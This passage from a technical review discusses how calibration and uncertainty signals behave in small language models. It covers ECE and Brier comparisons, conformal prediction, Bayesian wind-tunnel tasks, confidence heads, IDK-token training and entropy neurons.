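Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 60% confidence to 500 of its answers, of which 300 are right, and 40% to the other 500, of which 200 are right. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.60. A larger model gives 95% confidence to 500 answers, of which 400 are right, and 65% to the other 500, of which 200 are right. It is overconfident in both groups, with an ECE of 0.20, but its AUROC is 0.71 because its two groups differ more in accuracy.

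The Brier scores of these two models are almost the same, at 0.240 and 0.243, because the larger model's better sorting makes up for its overconfidence. Lowering its 95% confidence to 80% and its 65% confidence to 40% would keep its ranking the same and reduce its Brier score to 0.20. A researcher who looked only at ECE would choose the small model, although this simple correction makes the larger one clearly better.

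Stekel's results on a separate benchmark, System1-Arena, look similar. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors for all the options, so it can exceed 1.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 0.428 | 0.069 | 0.603 |
| 32M | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.610 |
| 68M | 0.466 | 0.133 | 0.595 |
| 150M | 0.475 | 0.174 | 0.617 |
| 400M | 0.510 | 0.164 | 0.593 |
| 1B | 0.539 | 0.191 | 0.579 |
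| Equal probability for every option | 0.328 | 0.038 | 0.616 |

Accuracy rises steadily, but the Brier score hardly changes because growing overconfidence offsets most of the gain. On the 145 tasks whose source material was not in the training data, none of the six models had a better Brier score than assigning equal probability to every answer.

Familiarity with the data seems to matter more for calibration than size. On a set of 22 text classification datasets, 18 of which came from sources in the training data, every encoder had an ECE below 0.09, and the 1-billion-parameter model had 0.049. Repetition seems to matter too. Stekel trained a 32-million-parameter encoder on the same questions about three times. It was more accurate than an encoder that took as many training steps but saw each question once, but its Brier score on a sample of System1-Arena was worse, at 0.672 compared with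 0.602. These results fit the argument from memorisation. The training loss for the whole family already included a Brier penalty, and removing the penalty when training the 32-million-parameter encoder slightly improved its Brier score.

In Stekel's results on the benchmark's private tests, a program with no learned parameters had the lowest ECE, 0.047. It applies hand-written rules and gives every option the same probability when no rule fits. The six encoders scored between 0.080 and 0.151.

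### BERT-tiny and the trouble with averages

Text classifiers can be even smaller. The two smallest that Desai and Durrett tested were fairly well calibrated on data similar to their training data. BERT-tiny, a pretrained encoder with two layers and about 4 million parameters, is closer in design to a language model. Vellore and Jha studied its uncertainty in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), but their method doesn't yield an ECE.

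The method, conformal prediction, outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. Vellore and Jha built the sets from BERT-tiny's internal activations. For each candidate label, they divided a text's distance from its nearest training examples with that label by its distance from the nearest examples with other labels. They kept the label unless this ratio was unusually high compared with the ratios for a separate set of examples.

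The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, provided that the new texts come from the same distribution as that separate set. A bad model gets larger sets. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, is therefore not evidence that BERT-tiny is less confident when it is wrong. Set size is more informative. On a two-label task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-tiny's correct sets contained 1.99 labels on average, so almost all of them included both labels. The average for RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, was 1.84.

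The guarantee also applies only to the average over all classes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, BERT-tiny's overall coverage looked nearly right. But the model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", and coverage for those questions was poor. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, coverage of the ungrammatical sentences fell to zero when ε was above 0.25.

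Vellore and Jha then set the thresholds separately for each class, which improved coverage on both tasks but did not fully fix it on BoolQ. RoBERTa-base also had poor coverage on CoLA before this correction, so small size is not the only cause. But RoBERTa-base responded better to the correction, and its coverage rose above the target. For a very small model, an overall score should probably come with separate results for each class, or for names and other hard tokens in next-token prediction.

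### Tasks with known probabilities

If a model gives "ball" a probability of 30% as the next word in a real sentence, nobody can say what the right probability was. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because the researcher can calculate the exact posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the evidence by Bayes' rule, and compare the model's output with it at every step. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*.

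One of the tasks uses a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some input–output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. Since each output occurs only once, every unused output is equally likely. Before the k-th pair, the correct entropy is

$$H(k) = \log_2(20 - k + 1),$$

which falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the model can't have memorised them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy with an average error of 0.003 bits. A comparison table in the same paper gives 0.007. A network of about the same size without attention was off by 1.85 bits.

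The other main task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. There are five states and five symbols, and each sequence begins with a description of the process. The correct probability of being in state j after t symbols is

$$p_t(j) \propto e_j(o_t)\sum_i p_{t-1}(i)\,q_{ij}.$$

The sum moves the previous probabilities forward one step, where $q_{ij}$ is the chance of going from state i to state j. Multiplying by $e_j(o_t)$, the chance that state j emits the observed symbol $o_t$, then gives more weight to the states most likely to emit that symbol. This is harder than crossing off used outputs, because the model must carry forward probabilities that change at every step.

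For this task, Agarwal and colleagues report an error of only 0.000075 bits for a transformer of 2.68 million parameters, but 0.049 bits for another of 2.7 million in their comparison of architectures. The larger figure is safer to rely on, and it is still small, since five equally likely states have an entropy of 2.3 bits. The stated size also looks wrong, because a standard transformer with the nine layers and width of 256 they describe has about 7 million parameters in its layers. At either size, the model is in the range used for interpretability experiments that need little compute.

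The model was trained on sequences of 20 steps. Its error on sequences of 50 steps was 0.029 bits, so it had learned a procedure that works beyond its training length.

#### What the ablations found

Agarwal and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the model trained on mappings. Removing any of the six layers raised the entropy error more than tenfold. When they removed single attention heads instead, they found that one head in the first layer mattered far more than the rest and that many later heads were partly redundant.

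The error grew more than tenfold, but it started at 0.003 bits, and ten times that is still only 0.03 bits. Deleting a whole layer from a six-layer network also usually damages everything the network does, so the result doesn't identify a component that deals specifically with uncertainty.

A more specific test used the hidden Markov task and a version of the model trained without attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, close to the full model's in absolute terms, but 1.79 bits at 50 steps. The later attention layers therefore let the procedure run for longer than in training.

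These experiments show that a few million parameters are enough to represent uncertainty almost perfectly on a narrow task with unlimited fresh training data. A language model of that size may not do so, because its weights must also encode vocabulary, grammar and facts.

#### The same kind of task at larger sizes

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) added a comparison of model sizes. In its task, a mapping of 16 numbers is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around at the end, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. After one input-output pair, the probability of a rotation is still 50%. If a second pair fits the same rotation, the probability rises to 94%, because an arbitrary mapping would match by chance 1 time in 15. A third matching pair raises it to 99.5%.

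When the tokens were ordinary integers, the average entropy error fell from 0.12 bits at 2.8 million parameters to 0.008 at 25 million and 0.005 at 152 million. When each sequence gave the symbols new meanings and listed them at the start, the error was 1.28 bits at 2.8 million parameters and still 1.17 bits at 316 million. The error was only 0.009 bits with arbitrary symbols whose meanings stayed fixed, so the obstacle was connecting the changing meanings to the arithmetic.

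The size effect with integers may be smaller than it looks. A longer run of the 25-million-parameter model still had an error of 0.097 bits after 436,000 steps, which is closer to the smallest model's result than to the shorter run's 0.008 bits. Training details can evidently make as much difference as a ninefold change in size.

Dalal and colleagues also used mappings that pair the symbols off, so that if A goes to B, then B goes to A. A model can recognise such a mapping without any arithmetic. Even the smallest transformer, with 2.8 million parameters, got within about 0.01 bits of the correct entropy on these tasks, including when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence. Frontier language models behaved roughly correctly, but their calibration error was about 55 times as large. That ratio is approximate because the researchers could see only the frontier models' top five token probabilities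 or a few samples. Still, a small model trained on exactly the right task can be far better calibrated on it than a large general one.

### Looking for the same geometry in language models

Agarwal and colleagues also found that, late in training, the small transformers' attention outputs lay along a smooth curve, and that an output's position on the curve tracked the correct entropy. These outputs are built from value vectors, which carry the information an attention head passes along. If language models contain the same curve, the small transformers would be a good place to study it.

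In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for a relation between last-layer value vectors and next-token entropy in Pythia-410M, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-1B and several larger models. They found the direction along which the value vectors varied most, then measured the rank correlation between position along it and entropy. On a mixture of prompts, the strength of this correlation was 0.32 in Pythia-410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama. On mathematics prompts it was 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51. All three models show some relation, but it is weak in Pythia and Phi-2.

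The evidence that the activations lie close to a line or curve is less reliable, because the paper gives conflicting figures. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the main direction accounts for 80% of the variation in one part of the paper and 12–25% in another. For Llama, the figures are 37% and 18.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues also gave the models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. For this task, they could calculate how uncertain an ideal observer would be about the label. In Pythia, Phi-2 and Llama, the activations shifted along the main direction as the number of examples grew, and shuffling the labels largely removed the shift. But the models' entropy differed from the ideal observer's by 0.31 to 0.44 bits, which is a lot when the entropy of a choice between two labels is at most 1 bit. The shift is good evidence that the direction responds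 to information in the prompt, but it doesn't show that these models come close to the exact posterior, as the small transformers did. For ordinary text, no one can calculate the exact posterior to compare them with.

In the most informative experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether Pythia-410M uses the direction by removing it from the value vectors in five layers at once. The correlation between the activations and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the calibration error on the labelling task changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions slightly improved calibration. The direction therefore seems to reflect the model's uncertainty without producing it, or else other parts of the network carry the same information. Since the initial correlation was only 0.27, the main direction may also have been a poor choice for this test. The smallest language model in the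 study is about 150 times the size of the wind-tunnel transformers, so the pattern remains untested in language models of a few million parameters.

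## Teaching a model to signal uncertainty at different sizes

Researchers can also train a model to signal its uncertainty. They can freeze the model and fit a small head to its internal states, which leaves its text predictions unchanged, however small the model is. Changing the model's own weights instead may produce a better signal, but it may also make the model worse at predicting text.

### Heads on frozen models

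In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built heads that detect false claims in a model's writing, such as a wrong number of Grammy awards in a singer's biography. For each token, the head takes as input the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and the attention weights, which measure how strongly the model drew on earlier tokens. The best heads used only the attention weights for the previous two tokens. The head passes both inputs through a transformer of one or two layers, averages the results over the tokens in the claim and outputs the probability that the claim is false.

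Mistral 7B wrote 3,300 biographies to provide its training data. GPT-4o split these into 57,671 claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or unknown, at a cost of about $100. The head therefore learned to predict GPT-4o's labels, which are sometimes wrong. *Gaokerena* (2026), which applies the method to small Persian medical models, adds that the original training ignored tokens outside the claims, such as punctuation and headings.

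Shelmanov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is higher when false claims rank above true ones. On new biographies, the head scored 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the best method that needed no training and 0.29 for random scoring, which equals the share of claims that were false. Although trained only on biographies, the head also beat every other method on six of seven new topics. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English text, also beat the untrained methods in Russian, Chinese and German.

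These results cover models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and don't show a size trend. The Gemma head's PR-AUC was only 0.46 on English biographies, but Gemma made fewer false claims, so a random ranking would score 0.13 instead of 0.29. PR-AUC measures only ranking, so a high score doesn't show that the head's probabilities are calibrated.

A head of this kind has about 10 million parameters. That is negligible next to Mistral 7B, but it is twice the size of a 5-million-parameter language model and eight times the number of non-embedding parameters in Pythia-14M. On such a small model, the head could compute much of the uncertainty signal itself. Fitting the same head to a copy of the model with random weights would test for this. If the head did equally well on that copy, the signal would not depend on anything the model had learned. A linear head largely avoids the problem, since on Pythia-14M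 it would have only 129 weights.

#### Smaller frozen models

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, tested a head of about 5 million parameters on frozen models as small as 1.7 billion parameters. The head compresses the attention maps and last-layer activations for a whole answer to a fixed size, then uses them to predict whether the answer is right. The table gives its results on competition mathematics, trivia questions and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

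| Frozen model | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Trivia AUROC | Trivia ECE | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MMLU-Pro ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The head ranked the smallest model's answers about as well as those of the larger models, but it was slightly less well calibrated there than on either 4-billion-parameter model. On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC differed more between the two 4-billion-parameter models than between the better of them and the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The design of the head also mattered, since a simpler classifier on the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, compared with 0.87 for the head.

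Ghasemabadi and Niu also used the head trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge answers from larger models in the same family. On the 4-billion Thinking model's answers, the head's AUROC was 0.93 for maths, 0.86 for trivia and 0.81 for MMLU-Pro, at most 0.03 below that of the larger model's own head. Presumably the larger model's answers were fed to the small model, and the head judged them from the small model's activations. If so, most of the signal can be obtained by running the answer through any similar model, and is not found only in the larger model's activations.

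A trained head may not be the best option for new kinds of questions. In *U-Space*, Rohrbach, Eisenbarth and Cavallaro (2026) measured uncertainty along a small set of directions in a model's activations. On reasoning benchmarks, their score transferred more reliably than supervised estimators. It also beat established baselines after they controlled for answer length. This control is useful because a head could otherwise do well just by learning that long answers are often wrong.

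None of these heads has a published result on a model of a few million parameters. The closest evidence comes from *UAT-LITE* (2026), a training-free method that introduces random variation into a BERT classifier and uses the resulting uncertainty to adjust the classifier's attention. It improved calibration by 12% in BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and by more in mid-sized models. The paper suggests that limited capacity may explain the smaller gain but doesn't test this.

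### The P(IK) head

Kadavath and colleagues trained an early example of a confidence output, the P(IK) head. The head resembles those above, but they fine-tuned the entire model along with it. The training loss depended only on the head's predictions, so it did not penalize the model for getting worse at predicting text.

The model gave 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Predicting two thirds gives the lowest loss on that question, so the head learned to predict from the question alone how often the model would be right.

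On new trivia questions, the 800-million-parameter model had a higher calibration error than the 52-billion-parameter model. When trained only on trivia, larger models generally had a higher AUROC on three unfamiliar tasks. But each model learned from its own right and wrong answers, so the models were not all predicting the same thing.

The table shows that even the largest model was often poorly calibrated on new tasks. The broader training added arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on the grade-school maths problems.

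| Test for the 52B model | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broader training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic result is another case of good ranking with poor calibration. After trivia training, the head separated the arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were far off. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get. Broader training helped on the unseen maths problems too, though it changed the head from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

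The head did respond to information in the prompt, although Kadavath and colleagues had trained it only on questions without accompanying text. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article containing the answer.

### The "I don't know" token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the language-modelling objective itself. They added an "I don't know" (IDK) token to the vocabulary and continued training on ordinary text. When the model's top prediction is wrong, the loss moves part of the target from the right token to the IDK token. The share that moves is

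$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the right token, $p_{\text{top}}$ is the highest probability given to any token, and Π is a cap, which they set to 0.5. The loss is then

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\ln p_{\text{right}} - \lambda \ln p_{\text{IDK}}.$$

If the right token has probability 0.1 and the top token has 0.4, λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375, so the target is 0.625 on the right token and 0.375 on IDK. If the right token had probability 0.3 instead, 0.125 of the target would move to IDK. When the top prediction is right, λ is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty of $-\ln(1 - p_{\text{IDK}})$, which discourages needless use of IDK.

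This objective conflicts with language modelling even in a model with spare capacity. Suppose one word follows a phrase 40% of the time, six others follow it 10% of the time each, and the model's probabilities already match these frequencies. Ordinary cross-entropy would not change them. But the model's top prediction is still wrong 60% of the time, so the new loss moves probability to IDK. If we treat λ as a fixed target at each step, training settles with about 18% on IDK and 44% on the most common word, whose share of the probability on ordinary words rises from 40% to 54%. A somewhat higher language-modelling loss after this training therefore doesn't show that the model has run out of capacity.

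#### Results by size

Cohen and colleagues measured precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall, the share of all questions answered correctly. Before training, Mistral 7B answered 52.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Training left this recall unchanged and brought precision to 72.5%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell to 20.5%, so the model gave about two fifths fewer correct answers. Training on the same text with ordinary cross-entropy changed accuracy very little, so the gains came from the new objective.

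Semantic entropy, which needs no training, came fairly close. It gave Mistral a precision of 68.5% and a recall of 52.5% on TriviaQA, and 68.7% and 20.4% on PopQA.

They repeated the training on Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Recall rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, up to Mistral 7B, while precision rose only slightly. But larger models already know more facts, so we would expect their recall to be higher even if the training worked equally well at every size. A better measure would be the share of its original correct answers that each model kept.

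#### The collapse at 70 and 160 million parameters

Training failed in the two smallest Pythia models. Their ordinary cross-entropy rose sharply, and their predictions moved towards equal probability for every token. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were right. Both models recovered somewhat by the end, but still predicted text worse than before this training.

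Cohen and colleagues traced the failure to the new token's starting probability, rather than to the models being too small to learn a second objective. In both models, this probability was so small that it rounded to zero, even with 32-bit numbers. This made the term $-\lambda \ln p_{\text{IDK}}$ enormous, and the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, became very large. In the 410-million-parameter model, the starting probability was also tiny, below 5 × 10⁻⁹, but it did not round to zero, and training was stable.

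A probability that small can result from how a new token is initialized. Cohen and colleagues gave the token a random vector. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a trained model can give all its existing tokens large logits without affecting its predictions. If those logits were around 110 and the new token's was near zero, its probability would be about $e^{-110}$, which is too small for a 32-bit float. Starting the new token's output vector at the average of the existing ones would give the token an average logit and probably avoid the problem.

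Other details point to initialisation and numerical precision as the cause. The two small Pythia models produced invalid numbers in 16-bit training whether or not the loss included the new terms, so Cohen and colleagues had to train them in 32-bit. BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, did not collapse, although it is smaller than one of the models that did. Its precision on one set of facts rose from 59.8% to 72.5%, while its recall fell to 53.0%. BERT differs from Pythia in design and training, but its success shows that a network of about this size can learn the objective.

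The diagnosis still needs a direct test. Cohen and colleagues suggested a different initialisation or a small starting bias towards IDK, but left the experiment for later work. A very large loss doesn't fully explain the damage, because with softmax and cross-entropy the gradient for each logit is its probability minus its target, which can't exceed 1 in size. Cohen and colleagues also capped the overall gradient. The collapse is therefore not evidence of a capacity limit, but its exact mechanism remains uncertain.

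Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three trained models. The original model had answered correctly in 9% of these cases for Mistral 7B, 13.5% for Pythia-2.8B and 18.5% for Pythia-70M. The Pythia-70M figure comes from a failed training run, so the higher shares in smaller models may not mean that the training interferes more with them.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

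Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, provide the clearest comparison of sizes. They asked a model trivia questions and, in separate prompts, asked whether it knew the answers. Their main measure compares how often the model says yes when its answer is right and when it is wrong:

$$d'_{\text{type2}} = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})\bigr) - \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\Pr(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})\bigr).$$

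The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that outputs "yes" for 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones scores 1.05. The score is zero if the model outputs "yes" equally often for right and wrong answers, however accurate it is.

The training method, ESMA, doesn't use gradients. In each of 750 rounds, it makes 32 copies of the model with small random changes to all the weights, tests each copy and moves the model towards the changes that worked best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no on whether it knows the answer matches the result. Without the first point, a model could score well by getting every question wrong and always saying that it doesn't know.

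| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 69.0% | 76.2% |

Before training, the larger models were much better at telling which questions they could answer, but afterwards size made almost no difference. The smaller models therefore seem to have had usable information about their own knowledge that their replies didn't reflect. The difference before training was not due to size alone, since Qwen1.5, an older 14-billion-parameter model, scored 0.21 before training and 0.88 after.

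The 1.5-billion-parameter model was the only one in the table whose accuracy fell. The two goals may have conflicted, but the fall was only one percentage point. Rewarding right answers alone raised this model's accuracy only to 44.2%, so it had little to gain. The 3-billion-parameter model gained more than 15 points. It is unlikely to have learned that many new facts, so it may have learned to give answers in the expected form.

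The choice of objective mattered more at this size. Park and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model. R-Tuning did well on its own measure, but the model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 21.2% and its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. Another method, calibration fine-tuning, reduced ECE from 0.804 to 0.078 in the 1.5-billion model, from 0.733 to 0.021 in the 3-billion model and from 0.610 to 0.037 in the 7-billion model. But it raised d′ by only 0.12 to 0.23, so most of the improvement was in the level of confidence, not in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

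Applying only the largest tenth of ESMA's weight changes produced 75% of the gain in d′ at 1.5 billion parameters, 78% at 3 billion and 83% at 7 billion. A tenth of the smallest model is about 150 million weights, 30 times as many as a 5-million-parameter model has in total, so these results don't show that a tiny model could learn the skill by changing few weights.

#### Accuracy and consistency

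Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They trained ten models to predict the probability they would give to the right option on a multiple-choice question. The questions came from five sets covering general knowledge, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a linear probe together with small LoRA adapters.

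Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. With the adapters on, the models could no longer answer questions. The original weights are unchanged, though, so a user could presumably run the model without the adapters to get an answer and with them to get a confidence score.

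Every model improved on every dataset, but Yax and colleagues report no size trend. They describe the models as having 3 to 9 billion parameters, although phi-4, one of the ten, has 14 billion. Even with phi-4 included, the range is too narrow to show much about very small models.

They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few options. For a question with M options, it is

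$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of three others, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is only 0.01.

When the test questions resembled the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy. For one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on arithmetic, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It was often highly confident on questions that it consistently got wrong.

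The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to follow accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data. For a small model, a trained head may therefore add little to the answer probabilities on unfamiliar questions. A fair test would compare the head with those probabilities on topics outside its training data.

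### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A model could predict its own accuracy by learning which questions are hard for models in general, as Moran and Whiting's results suggest untrained models often do. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design but different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's P(IK) therefore reflected something specific to that model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

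They then trained each model to predict the other's successes. For predicting A's results, the AUROC was 0.863 whether training started from A or B. For predicting B's, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. Starting from a model's own weights therefore helped in predicting B's results but not A's, and most of what the heads learned didn't depend on which model they started from.

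Park and colleagues used invented facts to control for general difficulty. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from about 1% to 52%. They then trained it with ESMA on real trivia. The model's d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge its knowledge of them. General knowledge about which questions are hard can't easily explain this, because no real-world source covers the events.

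But the model may only have recognised questions it had seen before. Recognition would still reflect that particular model's training, but it isn't the same as checking whether an answer is available. A researcher could separate the two by also training the model on fictional questions without their answers and testing whether it claims to know the answers. Park and colleagues ran their test with fictional questions at only one model size. It could work with much smaller models too, because the researcher decides which facts each model learns and can keep the number within its capacity.

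## Internal confidence signals at different sizes

Training can bring out information about a model's own errors that its replies otherwise omit. Several groups have studied where networks hold this information and how they use it. A probe can show that activations contain information about confidence, but only an intervention, such as an ablation, can show that the network relies on it. For example, Agarwal and colleagues removed a direction that tracked uncertainty in Pythia-410M, but the model's calibration hardly changed.

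### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

Every neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers has a fixed output vector. For each token, the network multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. An entropy neuron's output vector is large but points in directions that have little direct effect on the logits.

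Suppose the residual stream has a length of 3 after the final normalisation subtracts its mean, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The normalisation then divides by the standard deviation, which is proportional to length, so everything the output layer can read shrinks to three fifths of its former size. With three possible tokens, the effect is as follows.

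| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Loss if right, before | Loss if right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 87.6% | 3.0 | 74.0% | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 | 11.8% | 1.8 | 22.3% | 2.13 | 1.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 3.7% | 5.13 | 3.30 |

Token A stays on top, but the entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.98 bits. As the last two columns show, this increases the loss slightly when A is right but reduces it much more when C is right, which is why a network might learn to do it. Stolfo and colleagues observed the same trade-off in the strongest entropy neuron of GPT-2 Small.

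#### The ablation that established it

The candidates were last-layer neurons with large output vectors and little apparent effect on the logits. Weight decay shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, so such large vectors probably had some indirect use.

They then fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss changed, which is the total effect. Next they repeated the ablation but kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The remaining change is the direct effect. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through normalisation is

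$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

In the example above, removing the neuron while still dividing by the larger standard deviation would leave the logits at 3.0, 1.8 and 0. The direct effect would be zero and the share would be 1.

In GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some of them it was only a small fraction of it.

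GPT-2 Small's output layer converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions in this 768-number space by how strongly they affect the logits, and found that the weakest dozen or so have almost no effect. The output vectors of the six entropy neurons lie almost entirely within these weakest directions.

The neurons act, for example, when text repeats. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident when a passage of 100 tokens appears a second time. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its usual activation cut the entropy on the repeated passage by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On phrases that recur in ordinary text, it cut entropy by up to 20%. The neuron's activation also fell sharply when the researchers disabled an attention head that detects repetition. The researchers measured entropy and loss but not calibration error,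 so the evidence that these neurons improve calibration is indirect.

#### Token-frequency neurons

The same study identified token-frequency neurons, which directly change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Adding β times the log frequency multiplies a token's relative probability by its frequency to the power β. With β = 0.1, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of about 1.6.

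When a model is uncertain, its output tends to move towards the overall token frequencies. Some neurons push the output towards or away from these frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this in Pythia-410M by ablating neurons while holding the frequency component of the logits constant, and they also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B. One neuron in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

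### Entropy neurons in narrow networks

Entropy neurons do not get steadily stronger as models grow. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, the smallest model compared here, and in Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA2 7B, the two largest. It accounts for only 30–40% in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B, which fall in between.

Training may explain some of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M, one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off activations. The version with dropout had a more pronounced set of near-null directions. They compared only the output weights, so the result doesn't show that dropout makes entropy neurons stronger.

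"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" reports ablations of entropy neurons in models no smaller than GPT-2 Small. That model has a dozen near-null directions of its output layer, which take up 1.6% of its width. The same number would take up 9% of Pythia-14M's width of 128, and a quarter of a network of width 48. A narrow network presumably can't spare that many directions, since its output layer has to distinguish thousands of tokens with few dimensions.

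But a small model may not need a dozen near-null directions, because several neurons can add length along the same one. A single direction would be enough in principle, and that is 0.8% of Pythia-14M's width and 2% of the width-48 network's. Earlier layers can still use that direction to pass information to one another, so it isn't wasted. Width alone therefore seems a weak reason to expect small models to lack entropy neurons. Token-frequency neurons are perhaps even more likely to appear in small models, since a model needs to represent token frequency anyway.

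Testing Pythia-14M directly for entropy neurons would take little computation, because its last layer has only 512 neurons and there are only 128 output directions to rank. A weak result would be hard to interpret, though, because entropy neurons are also weak in much larger Pythia models. A small network built and trained like GPT-2 would make a better comparison with GPT-2 Small.

### Truth directions

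An entropy neuron can lower confidence, but the signal for when to do so has to come from other parts of the network. One possible source is a truth direction, along which a network's activations separate true statements from false ones. Truth directions are related to confidence but don't measure the same thing, since truth probes are usually applied to statements someone else wrote, while confidence probes are applied to the model's own answers.

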